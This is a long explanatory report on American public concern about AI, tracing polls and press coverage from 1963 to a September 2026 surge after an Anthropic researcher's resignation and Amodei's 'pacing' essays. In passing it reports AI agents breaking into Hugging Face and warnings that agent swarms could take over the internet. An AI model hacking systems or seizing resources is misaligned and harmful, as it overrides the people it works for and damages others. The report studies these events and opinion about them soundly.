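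Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and much less in their values. Evidence could therefore settle much of the debate in principle. People can measure the speed of progress each year, but it is much harder to learn safely whether we could recover from a serious failure. LeCun can point out that the misbehaving agents of 2026 did limited damage and that their makers are now correcting them, while Yampolskiy can answer that those agents were weak enough for people to survive their failures.

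## How has public concern changed since the 1950s?

In a large national survey in 1963, some Americans were already uneasy about thinking machines. Later polls show one sudden rise in general concern before September 2026, between December 2022 and August 2023. The evidence for the decades between the 1963 survey and that rise is patchy because pollsters kept changing their questions. Our World in Data describes long-run, comparable opinion data on AI as rare, and the existing polls are mostly American.

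### Giant brains and the survey of 1963

Evidence of public concern in the 1950s has to come from newspapers instead of polls. In a 1993 article, "The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine", the computer scientist C. Dianne Martin studied how the press had described early computers, which reporters often called giant brains. She argued that such images made people slower to accept computers at work and gave them false hopes of easy solutions to social problems. However, press coverage is only indirect evidence of what readers believed.

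Artificial intelligence was hardly in the news from 1956 to 1986. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched the short summaries of New York Times articles from those years and found only 40 that mentioned AI, the first in 1977, and 247 that mentioned robots. In the 1950s a "robot" was usually a guided missile, and in the next two decades it was often a spacecraft.

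The survey of May 1963 gives more direct evidence of public attitudes. Interviewers questioned 3,000 people in person, chosen to represent the American public. Robert Lee, a sociologist who worked for IBM, reported the results in the computing magazine Datamation in 1966 and in a journal article in 1970. He found two attitudes. The more common one was that the computer was a useful tool for business, science and the space programme. The other was that it was an "awesome thinking machine", a superbrain that worked by itself and might out-think people. Lee called the two attitudes independent, so someone who admired computers could also be uneasy about them.

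People were uneasy less about jobs than about the idea that a machine could do something they had thought only humans could do, which made them feel inferior. Turing had expected a similar reaction in 1951, when he said that we should feel humbled even if we could still switch the machines off.

Lee's 1966 article describes these attitudes without giving percentages, so it can't provide the first point on a graph of public concern. IBM had a commercial interest in the public being comfortable with computers, which makes Lee's report of unease more believable.

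Among educated people, the unease was strongest in those who had the least contact with computers, and it almost disappeared in those who worked with them. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had found little anxiety among about 60 users of a shared computer at MIT, and he thought the public's unease would pass as computers became familiar. But Lee doubted that the pattern would hold once people without technical training were using adaptive programs that could converse with them.

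### Polls about computers, 1971 to 1984

In 1971 Time magazine and a federation of computing societies sponsored a national survey in which 54% of adults agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, and 40% disagreed. A larger share thought computers would improve life, according to the research review in *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* (Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson, 1987).

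Four years later only 37% of adults agreed that computers dehumanise society, according to *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976). The figure came from 843 people in the United States and Germany who chose to answer a survey by Creative Computing, a hobbyists' magazine. About a third of them had training or experience in computing. Ahl called the result a positive shift in attitude, but the fall of 17 points may reflect who replied, and it is not good evidence that Americans had become less concerned.

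By 1980 the main worry in the polls was privacy. The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers* reports a national survey by the pollster Louis Harris in which 60% said computers had improved the quality of life. Slightly more than half saw computers as a threat to privacy, and 80% thought they made it easier to get confidential information improperly. In 1984 Reese and colleagues interviewed 1,076 Texans by telephone, and 52% thought the government would be able to use new communication technology to invade people's privacy.

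These figures don't show whether people still worried about a machine that could outthink them. That worry may have faded after 1963, or pollsters may have stopped asking about it.

### One question in 1987, 2015 and 2023

In 1987 the firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans what would happen to society if scientists really managed to develop computers with artificial intelligence. Monmouth University in New Jersey repeated the question in 2015 and again in January 2023, and Monmouth University Poll (2023) gives all three sets of answers:

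| Effect on society | 1987 | April 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| Equal amounts of harm and good | 29% | 43% | 46% |
| More good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |

The share of people who expected mostly harm from AI stayed about the same for 35 years, a period that included an AI winter, the rise of deep learning and the first two months of ChatGPT. The share who expected mostly good fell by half, and many more people chose the middle answer.

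Because the question begins with "if", people can come to expect AI sooner without changing their answer, as with Grace's question to AI researchers. This makes the steadiness less surprising.

Public awareness of AI grew much faster than pessimism about it. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI rose from 12% in 2015 to 35% in January 2023.

### Thirty years of The New York Times

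For the years between the polls of 1987 and 2015, the evidence again comes from newspapers. Fast and Horvitz searched the more than three million articles The New York Times published from January 1986 to the middle of 2016. They found just over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers then read each paragraph and marked how relevant it was to AI, how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and which of a list of hopes and fears it contained.

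AI's share of the newspaper's articles fell after 1987, reached its low in 1995, and rose steeply from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles about AI were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones. The newspaper published far more about AI in 2016 than in 1995, but its coverage had not become more pessimistic overall.

Fear of losing control of AI did become more common. The share of AI articles that mentioned it more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. But the workers found only 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so the figures for the quiet early years may depend on a handful of articles.

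The standard for labeling was also low, since a paragraph counted as mentioning a fear if just one of the three workers said so. Fast and Horvitz tested this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, and found that 81% of the paragraphs it labeled were correct. Requiring two votes would have removed the mistakes but missed 41% of the real cases. If the rule was equally accurate for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions were mistakes. These mistakes would not create a rising trend unless they were concentrated in the later years.

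Articles can also mention loss of control without expressing alarm. One example, from 2009, describes computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of control. Horvitz had commissioned that debate himself, at Asilomar, and his panel was sceptical of the danger.

As a partial check, the two researchers trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on five years of posts from Reddit, a large online forum. Mentions of loss of control rose there too. Reddit's users, though not journalists, are not typical of the public either.

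The Times was printing mainly optimistic articles about AI while more Americans expected mostly harm from it than mostly good. The pessimists outnumbered the optimists by about two to one in 1987 and by almost four to one in 2015. Newspaper coverage may have become closer to public opinion since then. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024) summarises a study of newspaper headlines, which found that both the amount of AI coverage and its negative tone increased after ChatGPT came out.

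### Pew's question since 2021

The best recent series comes from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington. It asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) lists every round:

| Date | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
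| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 15 points in all, and 14 of those points came in the seven and a half months between the second and third rounds. That period includes the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google, so the series cannot show which of them mattered, if any did. Since the third round, the figure has moved by no more than two points, which could easily be chance. The latest round had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points.

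Pew worded the question differently in 2021, giving a short definition and referring to "artificial intelligence computer programs", such as those that recognise speech or pictures. The change in wording probably made little difference, since the figure for December 2022, with the new wording, was only a point higher. In any case, the jump came later, between two rounds with the same wording.

The flat line after 2023 hides changes among people of different ages. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share who were more concerned than excited in each group:

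| Age | December 2022 | Summer 2023 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% |

Concern rose in every age group in 2023. After that, it rose another 13 points among adults under 30 and fell 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. These two changes roughly cancelled out. Young adults were the least concerned age group in 2022 and are now close to the most concerned.

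Other polls show the same change among young adults. Gallup (2026) reports that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 30% in 2023 and 27% in 2024.

Worry about jobs has also kept growing. In Pew's polls, the share of adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows a steeper rise on a similar question, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Over the same period, Quinnipiac also recorded a ten-point rise, to 64%, in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education.

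Pew's main question could miss much of this because it records whether a person's concern outweighs her excitement, not how strong the concern is. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now badly frightened would give the same answer both times. So the flat line is good evidence that, on balance, few people have changed sides since 2023, but much weaker evidence that nobody has become more worried.

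Neisser's hope that familiarity would calm people has not come true. Pew Research Center (2026) found that many more adults use chatbots than in 2024, about a quarter of them every day. Yet more people expect AI to affect them and society negatively than positively, and majorities think it is advancing too quickly. Lee's doubt about programs that converse with ordinary people therefore seems justified. He had found less unease among people who worked with computers, but they may have chosen that work because they already liked computers.

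### Fear of extinction

The polls discussed so far mostly concern AI's effects on daily life, work and society. Monmouth also asked how worried people were that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in January 2023. The 2023 sample was small, with a margin of error of 5.7 points, but an 11-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The share who were very worried grew from 16% to 25%.

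This rise came before GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's warnings. There are only two readings, so nobody can say when in the eight years it happened.

A 2015 Monmouth University poll found that 54% of people with no more than a high-school education worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence, compared with 28% of college graduates. Worry hardly varied with how much people had heard about AI.

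The polling company YouGov has more often asked a blunter question, how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. It first asked this in April 2023, with an unusually large sample of 20,810 adults. The figures below come from YouGov for April 2023, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) for November 2023, MarketingProfs for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) for the last two rounds.

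| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Fear of extinction fell by about ten points after the alarm of spring 2023, then rose most of the way back. Pew's measure hardly changed over the same period. People seem to have stayed wary of AI in general while worrying less about extinction for a time.

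The people who worried most in late 2024 were not the ignorant. Of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 49% were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of everyone. (They were judging their own knowledge, and someone who has read a lot of alarming articles may feel well informed.)

In early 2026, YouGov changed its question to ask about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, and 41% were concerned. This result does not show whether fear of AI had risen or fallen. Consistent respondents should be at least as worried about technology in general as about AI, but people may not think of AI unless somebody mentions it.

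A YouGov poll for Yahoo produced more dramatic headlines. It surveyed 1,770 adults online from 23 to 27 October 2025, and most of them thought it likely that AI would one day destroy humanity. In the same poll, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025). At least one person in nine must therefore have called both outcomes likely. Both could be true, since a machine less intelligent than people could still be deadly, but the overlap suggests that many people answer each such question separately, without a settled picture of the future.

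### How wording and samples change the answer

In 2023 the share of Americans who seemed to fear that AI threatened humanity ranged from under half to over three-quarters, depending on the question. HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity* reports a May Reuters/Ipsos poll, and WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports a summer YouGov poll of registered voters.

| Poll | What people said | Share |
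|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% |
| Monmouth, January | Worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race's existence | 55% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May | AI poses risks to humanity | 61% |
| YouGov, summer | AI could someday threaten the human race's existence | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |

More people usually agree when the claim is weaker. Almost anyone can accept that AI "could someday" be a threat, even someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand, but saying that you are worried also requires an emotion. Two of these figures, from the same company in the same year, differ by about 30 points, which is twice the whole rise in Pew's series. Reading the April and summer figures as a trend would suggest a surge in concern that did not happen.

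Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% of people chose in June 2026, while only 9% were mainly excited. Quinnipiac University offered no middle answer when it asked in March about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm, while 55% expected more harm. Someone could therefore quote a sound poll to claim either that the public is enthusiastic about AI or that it is not. Even so, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares several high-quality surveys, including four conducted between March and July 2026, and negative views outnumber positive ones in all of them.

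Roser used only probability samples, in which the pollster picks telephone numbers or addresses at random from a list that covers nearly everybody, so almost every adult has a known chance of selection. Pew, Gallup, Monmouth and Quinnipiac all work this way. YouGov uses an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys. It selects members who resemble the population and then weights their answers by age, sex, race, education and past votes. Weighting can correct for having too few young men, for example, but not for differences that nobody measured, such as a fondness for filling in surveys, or for people who click at random to finish quickly.

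Careless answers distort poll results most when a belief is rare. Suppose one respondent in ten picks yes or no at random. A belief that 3% of people hold will then appear to have about 8% support, while one that 46% hold will still appear to have about 46%. Roser gives the example of Holocaust denial. In one opt-in poll, a fifth of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, but only 3% did so when Pew put the same question to its own panel.

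YouGov's figures on extinction are still useful. If its panel leans the same way each time, that bias cancels out when rounds are compared, so the fall and recovery between 2023 and 2025 are more trustworthy than the exact level. Probability samples also have problems, because many of the people selected never answer, and a good small sample can still miss by several points.

### Agreement without salience

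All these polls measure what people say once a pollster has raised the subject. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters at the end of May 2026, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not rank it among their top two issues. Another 2% or so thought extinction likely and did rank AI in their top two. Voters who expected extinction were barely more likely than voters as a whole to rank AI that highly, at roughly one in fourteen compared with about one in seventeen.

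A voter may care a good deal about her third most important issue, so "don't care" is too strong. She may also think that extinction is far off, or that no politician can prevent it, and choose issues her vote could affect. But if a quarter of voters firmly believed that AI would probably kill everyone, more of them would probably rank it above the price of petrol. Many respondents were probably closer to saying that it wouldn't surprise them.

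Gallup's open-ended question about the country's most important problem is a harder test of public concern because people have to come up with the answer themselves. From January to August 2026, never more than 1% named technology, although at least half of Americans had been telling Pew for three years that they were more concerned than excited about AI.

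## What happened in the surge of concern in September 2026?

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that his employer and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. By Thursday his post had more than 150 million views, and senators on the left and right had taken up the warning. By the weekend the head of Anthropic was calling for the whole industry to slow down. Public opinion moved much less, at least on questions pollsters had also asked before September.

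### Two announcements in one day

Many people in the industry were uneasy before Coxon resigned. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The political response to the letter was much smaller than the one that came in September.

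On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. The AI proved that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof using an unreleased OpenAI model, and that a computer checked it in the programming language Lean.

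The work took 88 hours. OpenAI's researchers helped by passing key ideas between teams of agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). There was a dispute over credit. The night before, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted that he was exploring similar research with a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI admitted it had focused on the problem after hearing that others were working on it, but said it had not seen their work.

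This news was about AI's capabilities, and it mostly prompted worries about mathematics. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, feared that people would lose the understanding they gain by struggling with hard problems. He compared the AI to a gym machine that lifts your weights for you.

The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story on Coxon that evening, just before 8 p.m. in New York, according to The Daily Wire, which considered the whole episode staged. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says that Coxon had arranged the story before he posted. On the same day, perhaps by coincidence, Joe Rogan's popular podcast released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote "AI 2027".

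### What Coxon claimed

Coxon had worked for three years on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. He said neither company was acting responsibly, because both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, also quotes his prediction that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources".

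*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Coxon's argument more carefully than most reporters did. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not say it was fake. In his view, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

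In an interview for *Scoop* the next day, Mills (2026) reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried that it would do so later, because a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners". Coxon was making a forecast and a claim about what his colleagues believed, but the headlines suggested more. The Associated Press headline referred to what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", and the interview's headline called him a whistleblower, which normally means someone who exposes wrongdoing.

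He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which is good evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right.

### Hubinger's estimate

Some of Coxon's colleagues replied to his claim about their beliefs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best, but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Hubinger had already posted this when Stanciuc's article appeared at half past midnight in California.

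Two other safety researchers at Anthropic supported Coxon. Joe Benton called his account "broadly accurate", and Samuel Marks wrote that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones. Newspapers often treated all these statements as one warning, along with the essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a few days later. They differ a good deal:

| Person | What might happen | When | Probability given |
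|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone (as a belief he attributes to AI developers) | By the end of the decade | None |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | More than 10% |
| Marks | Human extinction or something similarly bad | Possibly in the next few years | None |
| Amodei | A swarm of AI agents becomes able to take over the internet | In 6 to 12 months | None |

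Hubinger agreed with Coxon, but his timeframe was about ten years and Coxon's was about four. A risk above 10% by 2036 is compatible with a very small risk by 2030. Even so, Hubinger's estimate was high for the field. In Grace's 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome over the next hundred years.

Amodei's warning is the only one of the four that people could check soon, between March and September 2027. It will still be hard to score, because he wrote that a swarm could be "capable" of taking over the internet. If none tries, people will have to judge from tests whether one could have done it.

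Hubinger's reply may have mattered as much as the resignation. Former employees of AI companies had given similar warnings before, but a company can suggest that someone who left was unhappy there. That suggestion is much harder to make about the person who runs the research in question and plans to stay.

### A hundred million views

The Associated Press reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but other outlets gave similar numbers as views, and one person can view a post several times without reading it. Mills counted 115 million views on Wednesday evening, and Fortune (2026) counted more than 150 million on Thursday.

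Comparing the count with those for earlier resignations is more useful, because all the counts have the same faults. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril, and his post got about a million. Coxon got about 25 times as many views as Leike and 150 times as many as Sharma. Lichtenberg, who collected the earlier figures, found no obvious difference between their arguments.

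Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

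Coverage also spread beyond the technology press to CBS, the BBC and the Guardian, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). By Saturday, Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* (2026) was describing worries that had reached "a boil inside the office and around the dinner table".

Americans already had another complaint about the AI industry. In February and March, most had come to oppose data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that run AI. Lichtenberg cites polls in which at least 71% opposed having one built nearby, which made data centres less popular than nuclear power stations. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new building. Politicians who attacked the AI companies in September were therefore taking little risk.

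### The sceptics' replies

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, called for a boycott of OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer products. The computer scientist Cal Newport thought this was a good start. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport was as angry with the companies as Coxon was, but he did not believe the forecast.

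Newport argued that "AI" is too broad a word for what Hubinger feared. An AI agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Millions of programmers use such agents without trouble. In his view, the dangerous ones are a narrow class with hacking tools, a model with its safeguards removed, few limits on their actions, and days to work unsupervised. He thought the companies could stop developing that class with almost no loss of revenue. He did not think agents built on language models could become superintelligent by themselves, but he expected them to cause serious harm.

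This is a fair description of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It is less convincing as a reply to Hubinger, who was talking about superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. Newport may also have underestimated what the companies would have to give up. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did not need hacking tools, but OpenAI left thousands of them to work for days, and AI companies plainly want more results like that.

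Lambert took a position between the two camps and complained that it was becoming a lonely one. He considered extinction too unlikely to discuss, but thought that AI might well contribute to disasters such as attacks on power grids or the misuse of biology. He believed that Coxon was sincere and that many employees at the leading companies, though perhaps not a majority, agreed with Coxon. He also thought that an atmosphere of "religious energy" at those companies distorted their employees' forecasts. His main technical objection was that AI can speed up some parts of AI research enormously without removing the human bottlenecks in the rest.

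### Amodei's essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on the weekend of 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on safety can keep up. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He argued that a more capable swarm of agents, behaving no better than the one in that attack, could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not give Coxon's resignation as a reason.

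He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need help from governments, partly because some forms of cooperation are legally difficult.
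3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Outside evaluators could confirm that a company was keeping a promise to slow down, but they do not slow anything down themselves. Amodei also said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training.

He said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable explanation as far as technical research goes, but he also argued that slowing down would give the public more time to decide how to use AI, and that was just as true in 2023.

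Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, both responded favourably to Amodei's plan (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). No leading company had paused when researchers asked for it in 2023, so their response was a change in what the industry was willing to say. But under the plan companies would slow down together, so a chief executive who welcomed it gave up nothing until the others agreed and a government approved.

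Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

### How far public opinion moved

Two polls allow a direct comparison, since each repeated a question from before 8 September.

| Poll | Opinion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
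| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative effect on society | 36% (August) | 39% (17–20 September) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |

Reuters's *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) correctly reports that 39% was a record, but Reuters/Ipsos had been asking the question only since March. The poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points. If the August sample was about as large, chance alone could produce a gap of roughly four points between the two polls. The true change might therefore have been anywhere from zero to twice the measured change.

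Neither question mentions extinction, which was what Coxon and Hubinger had warned of. YouGov's September poll did report a rapid rise in concern.

The month's most striking figures came from questions with no earlier results for comparison. Quinnipiac University found that 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival, including 38% who were "very" concerned. The news did not necessarily cause this concern, since about the same share of registered voters had told YouGov in 2023 that AI could someday threaten human survival. In October 2025, in the YouGov survey for Yahoo, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity and 63% that it would advance beyond human control. The wording differs too much to measure a trend, but clearly most Americans would have agreed with some version of the warning well before Coxon gave it.

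The change was probably in how many people were thinking about the dangers of AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but even half that share would be a large audience for a dispute about the pace of research.

The polls also show what people wanted done:

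- In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought that slowing AI development would be good and 13% that it would be bad.
- Asked to choose, 73% in the same poll put safe development ahead of keeping America's lead over other countries, while 23% put the lead first.
- Quinnipiac University offered four options for what AI companies should do. Slowing down was the choice of 47%, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.
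- In the Quinnipiac University poll, 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

Amodei could find a lot of support for his plan in these numbers, but not for leaving it to leaders of AI companies like himself. Only 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in those leaders, and 45% had none.

### From October to December

By early October, some of the public's displeasure had shifted to President Trump and Congress. In that month's Reuters/Ipsos poll, nearly six in ten registered voters faulted them for not taking the threat from AI seriously.

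Voters still did not treat AI as urgent, and other issues topped October's polls on priorities. SmarterArticles suggested on 12 October that a typical reader had seen Hubinger's estimate and within the hour asked a chatbot to draft an email. Someone can find today's chatbots useful and still fear what companies will build next. In the 2025 Yahoo survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

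Interest lasted longer within the industry. In November Amodei published a second essay, which turned his general proposal into principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary published on 2 December, discusses five of them: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-level access, pacing in general, and a speed limit to stop AI from taking over AI research completely. The speed limit went well beyond the September commitment, in which Amodei wrote only that companies should pursue such self-improvement very carefully, "if at all". Mowshowitz also discusses OpenAI's wish to pace development.

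Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also objected that people often imagine building AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, a view that Hubinger's number had encouraged. He wrote that the risk depends instead on what companies and governments do. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that all will be well if everyone does their job. But Amodei's point about dice is sound, and it is compatible with Hubinger's estimate. Hubinger could have reached "more than 10%" by considering how companies and governments were likely to behave, in which case better behaviour should lower the estimate.

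## Do gains in capability explain the rise in concern?

Hinton, Bengio and Amodei all became more worried about AI at least partly because it was improving faster than they had expected. The capability explanation applies the same reasoning to everyone else. At its strongest, it goes like this:

1. Many people have long accepted that a very capable machine could be dangerous, but few worry about one they expect to arrive long after they are dead.
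2. A new system shows them that such a machine is closer than they thought.
3. They become more worried, even though nobody has given them a new argument.

The first step is plausible, since in 1987 about four in ten Americans already expected AI to do mostly harm if scientists ever managed to develop it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) suggest that ChatGPT increased interest and investment, which then raised concern about existential risk. They prefer this explanation to the accusation that talk of extinction created the hype, mainly because it is simpler.

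If gains in capability explain the rise in concern, concern should rise when capability rises. It should rise first among the people who see new systems first, such as researchers and heavy users. It should also rise wherever people use the same systems, since ChatGPT is as capable in Seoul as in Chicago.

### Capability and concern over time

The research group Epoch AI combines models' scores on many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For reference, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The table shows the share of Americans who told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI, along with the best model's score at the time of each poll.

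| Pew's poll | More concerned | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | About 104 | Gopher (released a month later) |
| December 2022 | 38% | 119 | GPT-3.5 |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 126 | GPT-4 |
| August 2024 | 51% | 130 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| June 2025 | 50% | 147 | o3 |
| June 2026 | 52% | 162 | Claude Fable 5 |

The first two scores come from an older edition of the index, and Epoch AI warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

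Concern jumped once, between the polls of December 2022 and summer 2023, when the best score rose by about 7 points. Over the next three years the best score rose by another 36 points, but concern did not rise. The jump in concern also came before progress sped up. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by 6 points a year until September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and has risen by 14 points a year since then. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering.

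Concern can't go above 100%, so a fair test has to allow for a ceiling. One way is to assume that each extra point on the index multiplies the odds of a person being mainly concerned by the same amount. Those odds rose from 38:62 to 52:48 in 2023, a factor of about 1.8 for 7 points. At that rate, another 36 points would have made about 95% of Americans mainly concerned by June 2026, but the actual figure was 52%. GPT-3.5's true score might have been as low as 104, which would make the effect of each point much smaller, but even then the prediction would be about 74%.

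Fear of extinction tracks gains in capability even less closely. In YouGov's polls, it fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, while the best capability score rose from 126 to about 137.

The surge in concern in September 2026 didn't follow a new record either. Claude Fable 5 set the record on 9 June, and no model on Epoch AI's list had beaten it by 1 September, a week before Coxon resigned. But the list doesn't include the unreleased model that OpenAI used for the Navier–Stokes proof, and people inside the companies could see progress that wasn't reflected in the index.

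A defender of the capability explanation has two decent replies. One is that the recent gains are hard for most people to see. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability when reasoning models arrived, but those three mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies can check answers in these subjects automatically, which makes it easier to train models on them. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails might hardly have noticed the difference.

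The other reply is that Pew's question doesn't measure whether worried people have become more worried. AI may also have moved up people's list of worries. In June 2026 the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration (GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*). The poll has no earlier round for comparison, so it can't show whether AI has moved up.

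### Do the people closest to AI worry first?

Some gains in capability did raise concern. Bengio changed his mind within months of trying ChatGPT. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for help in pacing development, weeks before most of the public heard a similar warning.

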